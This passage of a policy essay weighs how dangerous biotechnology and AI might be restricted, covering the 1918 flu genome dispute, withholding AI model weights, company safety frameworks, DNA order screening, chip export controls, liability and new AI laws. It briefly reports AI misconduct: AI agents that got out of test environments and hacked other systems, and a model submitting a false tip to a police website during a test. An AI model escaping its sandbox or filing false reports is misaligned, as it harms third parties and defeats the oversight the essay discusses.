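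| Machines as intelligent as people | Continue | Feared them, but set no definite limit |

If Phoenix and Drexler were right that manufacturers don't need the machines on Kurzweil's list, they would lose little by giving them up. But Kurzweil did not expect this restraint to be enough. He also wanted regulators, defences against each technology and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. Like Joy, he therefore accepted some loss of privacy, although critics such as More made surveillance a main objection to relinquishment.

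To show that nobody could give up a whole field, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's claim that people cannot get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, because all the parts depend on one another. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks were deeply entangled, which is awkward for his argument because fine-grained relinquishment depends on separating them. He could answer that people can refuse to build a particular machine even if the knowledge behind it has many good uses. The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria but still make mirror molecules are doing this.

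This answer leaves everyone with most of the knowledge needed to build the dangerous machine. That worried Joy because he thought danger arose from a series of small, sensible advances. Kurzweil described their disagreement as one about the "granularity" of relinquishment. That is mostly fair for genetics and nanotechnology, where they disagreed about how long before the dangerous step research should stop. They disagreed more about intelligent machines, because Kurzweil welcomed them and put nothing about AI on his list.

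Joy later moved closer to Kurzweil's emphasis on defence. KurzweilAI's *How much do we need to know?* (2006) reported that Joy's venture-capital firm had announced a $200 million initiative to fund biodefence and other projects.

### The 1918 flu genome

By early October 2005 the American government had put the full genome of the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in GenBank, a public database. On 9 October Kurzweil called for the data to be removed, as KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reported. Eight days later he and Joy published their article in the *New York Times*.

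In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2005), they called the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". They argued that no responsible scientist would publish exact plans for an atomic bomb, and that a virus would be easier to make because it needs no rare materials, though they admitted that making it from scratch would be difficult. They also thought a contagious virus could kill many more people than a single bomb.

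Kurzweil and Joy wanted to withhold only part of the findings. According to the text in Politech (2005), scientists could report, without publishing the whole sequence, that a certain mutation might help explain why the virus was so deadly. Kurzweil and Joy would have shared the rest with researchers who gave assurances about security. They also wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications and called for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences, as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication*.

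Those who favoured publication had good reasons too. Kurzweil and Joy themselves reported that the government wanted to learn how the virus had evolved. Bird flu was spreading in Asia, and the sequence could help scientists recognise dangerous mutations in new strains. Lederberg had earlier warned, in *H1N1-influenza as Lazarus*, of the continuing threat from flu viruses that live in birds. According to a blog post, *Avian flu and 1918* (2005), the journal *Science* required release of the genome as a condition of publishing the research. Such rules let other scientists check the work. The board that advises the American government on dangerous biology had also reviewed the research and supported publication.

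Withholding the data on the 1918 flu virus could still have made a difference. The sequences of five of its eight gene segments were already public, but nobody could rebuild the original virus without the other three. Few other groups could have sequenced those, because the work relied on rare tissue from people who died in the pandemic, including a woman buried in frozen ground in Alaska.

The 1918 flu virus's genome stayed online, and nobody is known to have used it in an attack. In 2010 researchers found that a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu protected mice against the 1918 virus, so the virus might do less harm today than Kurzweil and Joy feared. They could not have known this in 2005. Their argument would be much stronger for a virus that hardly anyone was immune to.

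Some researchers now restrict access to their riskiest data. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers missed many of them. The team helped to improve the software before publishing, then gave the riskiest data to a nonprofit, which checks who is asking and why before sharing it. This keeps the data from casual readers while letting qualified scientists check the work, but it depends on the nonprofit making good decisions and keeping the files secure.

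### Who can withhold an AI model?

A company that keeps an AI model on its own computers has some of the control that Merkle wanted over his constructors. It can refuse users' requests or shut off their access. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download a complete working copy.

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the largest, citing the risk that people would use it to produce false news and spam. In August two graduates of Brown University released their own version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. OpenAI published its largest version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but somebody leaked it within about a week.

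The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, while several Chinese companies publish theirs. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is a better test than prompting the original model for harmful output, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model too.

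A biology model called Evo 2 shows how retraining can partly undo a precaution. Its makers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers then restored some of the missing ability by training the published model on viruses that infect humans.

Withholding becomes less effective as more groups can make the same thing. Suppose ten companies each have a dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, even though on average nine of the ten would hold back. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It was a smaller problem for the 1918 genome because few people had the tissue.

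### What do AI companies promise?

The safety frameworks of AI companies are a much more important successor to the Foresight scorecards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept and not to develop or release a model they could not keep within those limits.

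The frameworks are broadly similar. A company names abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and decides what level of ability would require stronger safeguards. It then tests each new model against those levels. Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, for example, included filters to block help with weapons and measures to make the model's weights harder to steal.

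This is more useful than a general vow to do no harm, because outsiders can check whether a company did what it said it would do. But the company still chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results, often while its staff are waiting to release a product.

Outside evaluators began to get much closer access to AI companies in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the nonprofit METR had access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI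 can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with bank examiners somewhat overstates METR's power. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change its behaviour. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and can only publish what it finds. Still, evaluators with this access can notice a broken promise that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about.

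They cannot stop a company from changing the promise openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the decision. This may be reasonable, because one company's caution does less good if a rival has already released something equally dangerous, but it makes the promise weakest when competition is most intense.

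Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks, as NIH revised its rules on spliced DNA. That revision followed evidence that the danger was smaller than people had thought, which makes it easier to trust than one that follows a rival's product launch. A company could announce changes several months ahead or give an outside body the power to reject them, but either step would be voluntary. Hughes considered codes of ethics and self-regulation "welcome first steps", mainly because they could give governments time to write enforceable rules.

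## What can governments do short of a ban?

The enforceable rules that Hughes wanted do not have to be bans. Governments can license research, control its key supplies, make companies pay for the harm they cause, fund defences, demand information or set up international bodies. Most of the research can continue under any of these measures. Governments have tried all six, so there is some evidence about what each can do.

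### Licences for fertility clinics

Since 1991, fertility clinics and embryo researchers in Britain have needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Parliament sets the outer limits, such as bans on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days and on implanting an embryo with edited genes. Within those limits, a laboratory describes its plans, inspectors visit, and a committee decides whether to grant a licence and on what conditions. Anyone who works without a licence can go to prison.

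Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority can allow one step of research and forbid the next. In 2016 it gave the London biologist Kathy Niakan permission to edit donated embryos to study early development, but not to implant them.

A government can also introduce a new treatment gradually. Some women have faults in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and risk passing on a fatal disease. Doctors can replace nearly all of these mitochondria with healthy ones from another woman's egg. The change is heritable, because a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children. Britain's Parliament approved the technique in 2015. The country's fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and considers each patient separately. In July 2025 the clinic's doctors reported the first eight births.

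McKibben expected that clinics allowed to repair embryos would go on to improve them. That hasn't happened in Britain so far, where doctors have made this one repair without going on to try to improve intelligence or temperament. The 14-day limit has also stayed in place since 1990, although the authority recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend it to 28 days.

A licence's main weakness is that it applies only in the country that issues it. In 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a boy after a similar mitochondrial treatment, which he had completed in Mexico because American rules did not allow it. Genetic data is even easier to send abroad than patients are. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that British couples were asking their clinics for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company, which ranked the embryos by predicted intelligence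 and height. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos that way, but they cannot easily stop a couple from learning the ranking.

Fukuyama wanted a similar agency in the United States because he thought the powers of the existing ones were too limited. The Food and Drug Administration judges whether a treatment is safe and effective, not whether it is ethical, and the rules of the National Institutes of Health bind only institutions that take its money. He and the policy analyst Franco Furger later drew up a detailed plan, with the British authority as one of their models, but Congress never created the agency. The country still relies on the clause against embryo editing, which lapses unless Congress renews it every year.

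Licensing suits fertility medicine because clinics have fixed addresses, need patients and employ doctors who could lose their careers. It would be much less effective against a programmer or a lone biologist who never applied for a licence.

### Screening orders for DNA

Governments can monitor the companies that supply biologists, even if they cannot monitor every biologist. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes one of the first proposals to do this, which the Harvard biologist George Church circulated in June 2004. Companies would compare every order for synthetic DNA with the genomes of dangerous germs, and a clearinghouse would investigate matches and look for related orders at other companies. The government would license the machines and chemicals used to make DNA. In the version Hughes summarised, each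 machine would also carry an electronic locator and block attempts to make dangerous sequences.

Two years later a reporter for *The Guardian* tested the suppliers. He invented a company and had 78 letters of smallpox DNA sent to a house in London. The whole genome has about 185,000 letters, so the fragment was harmless, but the story embarrassed an industry in which many companies did not check their orders.

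Screening software first compares a DNA order with a database. If there is a match, a specialist examines it and the company investigates the customer, then fills, refuses or reports the order. The specialist's review is the expensive step. In 2009 two large manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human review with an automatic list. Critics said this would catch less than the methods many companies already used, and the two withdrew the proposal within months. But specialists' wages did not fall as DNA kept getting cheaper, so a company that skipped the checks could undercut one that made them.

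Most of the gene synthesis industry screened orders even though the American guidance, introduced in 2010, was voluntary. The genetics institute JCVI reviewed the guidance's first five years and found it "reasonably successful". A consortium representing about 80 percent of the trade in gene-length DNA had agreed to strict checks. But screening can miss dangerous orders. In a test the FBI approved in 2023, MIT researchers ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

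On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order of 50 letters or more through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA printers must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, which is close to what Church wanted.

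An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against everyone who works there. But the policy does not bind people who use private money, and a lone killer would presumably be one of them. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

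*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which recounts reporting by *Science*, describes other gaps that specialists found. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that someone could split an order among several suppliers, none of which would see the whole, a problem Church's clearinghouse was meant to address. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new machines, not the many already in laboratories, and that biologists can alter a germ without ordering its DNA from scratch. NIST also may not get enough money for its new duties. That could matter a great deal because screening software needs constant updates, as *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* (Hindustan Times) argued after researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past such software.

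Congress could close the largest gap. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write rules on screening. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), as did leaders of companies that make DNA. Those companies have a commercial reason to support a law as well as a public-spirited one, since it would impose the same costs on rivals that now skip the checks.

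Other governments are at different stages of adopting screening rules, according to Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). Britain has published detailed but voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring every company that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue. It expects the law to pass in 2027. A New Zealand bill has stalled because it also deals with genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, although some of its largest manufacturers follow the consortium's standards, and it has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that existing treaties oblige governments to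 require screening, but nobody enforces that reading.

American rules can reach beyond the United States because foreign suppliers want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins think such rules could plausibly affect about half of all orders worldwide. That is a large share for one country's law, but an attacker could still order from a supplier the rules don't reach.

Screening that covers only some suppliers is worth more if attackers don't know which ones it misses. By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80 percent screen and each of those catches nine bad orders in ten, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72 percent chance of failing. If he tries three suppliers,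 the chance that at least one fills the order is 1 − 0.72^3, or about 63 percent. He will probably also have set off an alarm, so much depends on whether the police follow it up. If he knows which companies don't screen, he can go straight to one of them, and his chance of failing falls to zero. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep it hard to tell which suppliers would let an order through.

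Even with these gaps, screening is one of the best answers to Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction. As long as most people need a supplier to turn a sequence into a virus, a few hundred companies can do much of the monitoring just by checking orders.

### Licences to export AI chips

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to synthetic DNA, because AI companies need them and very few manufacturers can make them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China. Unlike DNA suppliers, who can examine each sequence, export officials cannot examine each use, since the same chip can be used to forecast the weather or to train a model that breaks into computers. They have to judge the buyer and the destination instead.

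The controls have limited China's computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. The effect on Chinese models is much smaller, since the best one is only about three months behind the best public American model.

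Part of the reason is that Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in exaggerating this effect, however.

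Export controls also give China a reason to do without American chips. In December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. The controls do not make American models safer, and they may even encourage American companies to use their lead to go faster. Export controls help one side in the race, and they would reduce the danger to both countries only if the two used the same records of chips to check an agreement.

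### Who pays for a catastrophe?

Joy hoped that insurers would do much of a regulator's work. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has reason to find out how likely it is, and to charge careless customers more. This works for hazards of ordinary size. American nuclear power companies have had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the companies contribute to a fund that brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The insurers send their own engineers to inspect the plants.

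The law also caps what the companies owe, so the public bears the rest of the risk. Hughes objected that the original act gave the industry half a billion dollars of public insurance without requiring it to solve the nuclear waste problem.

Removing the cap on liability would not solve the problem, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Japanese law sets no limit on what a nuclear company owes after an accident, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not pay for the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The government had to take control of the company the next year, and its estimate of the total cost has since passed 20 trillion yen, well over 100 billion dollars.

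An invented example shows how this distorts a decision. A company worth 1 billion dollars is considering research that would earn it 20 million dollars a year. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the research causes a plague that does a trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 million dollars a year, five times the profit, so the research should not go ahead.

| What the law requires | What victims could collect | Average yearly cost to the company | Result for the company |
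|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance | 1 billion | 0.1 million | Earns 19.9 million and goes ahead |
| Insurance for 10 billion | 11 billion | 1.1 million | Earns 18.9 million and goes ahead |
| Insurance for the full trillion | 1 trillion | 100 million | Loses 80 million and stops |

Joy's scheme depends on the last row, but no insurer could sell that policy. The broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about 715 billion dollars of capital at the end of 2024, and they need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. If the law required a trillion dollars of cover, it would stop both this research and a project a thousand times safer, because neither could buy the policy. If the law required only 10 billion, the insurer would ignore about 99 percent of the damage.

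An insurer would also have to guess whether the 1 in 10,000 figure was right. Insurers price fires and car crashes from long records of claims, and nobody has such a record for engineered plagues. If the true chance were 1 in a million, the average damage would be 1 million dollars a year and the research would be well worth doing.

In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy for AI, in which courts would make companies pay extra for small accidents that could easily have been disasters. Suppose that in the example there are 100 small leaks for every plague, so the company has a 1 in 100 chance of a leak each year. If a court charges 10 billion dollars for each leak, an insurer has to collect 100 million a year, which equals the average annual damage from the plague. The insurer then has to cover only 10 billion, which it can do. But a judge would have to charge 10 billion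 dollars for an accident that may have hurt nobody. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents happen before catastrophes, and the judge would have to know how many to expect for each catastrophe.

Insurance also does nothing about someone who wants to cause the plague, since he won't buy a policy and won't be around to sue.

### A tax to pay for defences

Governments can also pay for protection directly, and Hughes expected they would have to. When he wrote, the United States was setting up an agency, BARDA, that would pay companies in stages as they met goals in developing a drug or vaccine.

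Government spending on defenses against biological attack has proved useful. The Danish company Bavarian Nordic developed a safer smallpox vaccine with US government money because officials feared an attack with the virus. No attack came, but the vaccine also worked against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. Doctors did not have enough doses, because the United States had let some 20 million in its stockpile expire.

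Public money is unreliable because governments lose interest when a danger seems remote, or change their minds about the science. In August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects on messenger RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although the technology had produced vaccines quickly in 2020.

Hughes wanted to fund research on safe design and defences from a steadier source, a targeted tax on the firms that profit from dangerous technologies. A tax of 1 percent on companies with combined revenue of 50 billion dollars would raise 500 million dollars a year, enough to replace those cancelled projects. He contrasted his tax with Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic sites, which he said had used taxpayers' money.

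Superfund began as an example of what he wanted. From 1980, a tax on oil and chemical companies paid for much of the work. Congress let the tax lapse in 1995, which shifted more of the cost to ordinary taxpayers, and didn't restore it until 2021 and 2022. A targeted tax can therefore pay for protection, but industries will lobby against it and may avoid paying it for decades. A tax on revenue also costs a careful company as much as a reckless one, so it doesn't make anyone safer by itself.

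### Reports, audits and fines for AI companies

Most AI laws so far demand information. They make some of the companies' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory and require them to report accidents.

| Law | Who it mainly covers | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above 500 million dollars in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 million dollars per violation |
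| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue | 72 hours | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act, with full powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above about 10^25 operations | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

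Both state laws make large developers publish a safety framework, and California's also protects employees who report dangers. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A legally required audit is much harder to withdraw than the access Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given outside evaluators.

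The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can test a model itself and restrict its sale. For a company with 20 billion dollars in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be 600 million dollars. New York's maximum for a first violation is 1 million dollars, which the same company takes in about every 26 minutes. A small fine can still matter if the publicity is damaging, but a company hurrying to release a model might accept it as a business expense.

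The thresholds are also a weakness because they measure training computation rather than capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so California's duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to them. The European threshold is ten times lower and covers more models, but it will become outdated in the same way.

It is too early to know whether these laws prevent accidents, and many accidents may fall outside them. In July 2026, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. The tip was marked as spam and hurt nobody, so it probably isn't a critical safety incident under California's law, which mainly covers deaths,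 injuries and the loss of control over dangerous models.

Governments could also learn about near misses through confidential reporting, as they do in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports. AI companies might report more of their small failures if the law rewarded them for it, though regulators would then have to forgive some behaviour that deserved a fine.

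The first large test of regulation may come in Europe. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption leaves the Commission without authority over this kind of testing. If they are right, the law applies to a model when it is sold but not when it is tested in the laboratory, where Joy expected some of the worst accidents to begin.

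### Could one regulator cover the world?

All these national tools have gaps at the border, and Hughes concluded that only a global regulator could close them. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, and penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force for countries that refused. Much of the monitoring would be automatic. Satellites would scan for heat from runaway nanomachines, health agencies would identify new diseases, and the networks that fight computer viruses would watch for dangerous AI. Analysts would also read scientific publications to find researchers whose work might become a threat.

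His main argument against relinquishment was that countries would not give up the benefits of these technologies or open their laboratories to inspectors. The objection about inspectors applies equally to his own proposal, and he admitted that a powerful global agency might sound as "quixotic" as abolishing the technologies. Still, his proposal would demand less of countries than Joy's, because they could keep the benefits. He also thought that free societies have an advantage in finding threats, since trade unions and citizens' groups can raise the alarm. That is a good reason to protect such groups, but the secret programmes he feared most are in countries that don't protect them.

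Less ambitious bodies are easier to create. In 2006 the law professors Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester compared models for regulating nanotechnology internationally, from formal arms-control treaties to looser cooperation. They gave several reasons for countries to act together: harm can cross borders, regulators can share expertise, and common rules prevent a "race to the bottom" in which each government relaxes its standards to attract industry. They were tentative about every model's prospects.

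The right form of international cooperation depends on its purpose. If regulators mainly need to share expertise, shared tests and regular meetings may be enough. Preventing a race to the bottom takes binding rules and some way to punish countries that break them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that didn't join. Its members have since phased out nearly 99 percent of these chemicals. They gave up very little, because few companies made the chemicals and industry found substitutes, but a country would lose much more by giving up advanced AI.

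Helbing and Ienca argued in *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation* (2024) that governments should regulate converging technologies together, for three reasons. First, most laws cover a single field or product, but a brain implant may be a medical device, a computer and a source of private data at once. Second, official tests are too narrow. Regulators check whether an implant causes infection or bleeding, but not whether it alters the patient's personality. Third, national laws don't protect people from what happens abroad.

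They proposed ten principles, some of them very specific. For example, nanoparticles in the body should break down within a reasonable time, and the law should punish hacking a person's implant at least as severely as hacking critical infrastructure. They also suggested creating a new international organisation, because the existing ones should have solved most of these problems by now but have not.

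The evidence for a new organisation is weak. If the United Nations has failed because its members disagree, the same governments would probably disagree in a new organisation too. A single body covering everything from gene editing to robots would also need a very wide range of expertise, as would the convention ETC wanted for judging all new inventions. The complaint about narrow tests is more persuasive, but an ordinary medical regulator could fix the problem by asking for another test.

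Helbing and Ienca cited the United Nations' failure to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making each decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva did agree to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

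In 1995 countries used the same arms convention to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before such weapons were common. Armies had little need for those lasers, but the war in Ukraine has shown that they have a great need for drones. According to an internal memo of 30 November, reported by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon aims to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, more than a year before the experts' deadline. Several armies may have built their plans around autonomous weapons before there is a text to limit them.

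### Which tool fits which danger?

| Tool | Accident | Deliberate misuse | Competition between states | Slow social change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Good where the work needs a clinic or laboratory | Weak, because attackers don't apply | Weak, because work can move abroad | Some use, since a regulator can refuse enhancements |
| DNA screening | Little use | **Best fit**, while attackers need suppliers | Little use against a state that makes its own DNA | None |
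| Chip export controls | Little use | Some use against large projects | Slow a rival, but may speed up the race | None |
| Liability and insurance | **Best fit** for losses a company can pay | None | None | Little use |
| Public funding of defences | Good for disease and software | Good, if the defence arrives first | Some use if countries share the defences | Little use |
| Disclosure, audits and incident reports | **Best fit** for learning from small failures | Some use | Little use against secret programmes | Some use, because voters learn what companies are doing |
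| International bodies | Some use | Some use | **Best fit**, but slow and hard to enforce | Little use |

Licensing is the only tool in the table that does much to address McKibben's worries. A regulator could stop parents from buying taller or smarter children, which would end the race between the two families and prevent a division into GenRich and GenPoor. It could also refuse a procedure because the child cannot consent.

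None of these tools addresses his worry that life will lose its meaning when machines do the things people used to be proud of doing. A program that draws cartoons can be licensed and insured, and it can pass an audit. A government could make the program's owners pay the cartoonists whose work they copied, and could tax the owners to support artists, but it could not restore the feeling of having done something that only a person could do.
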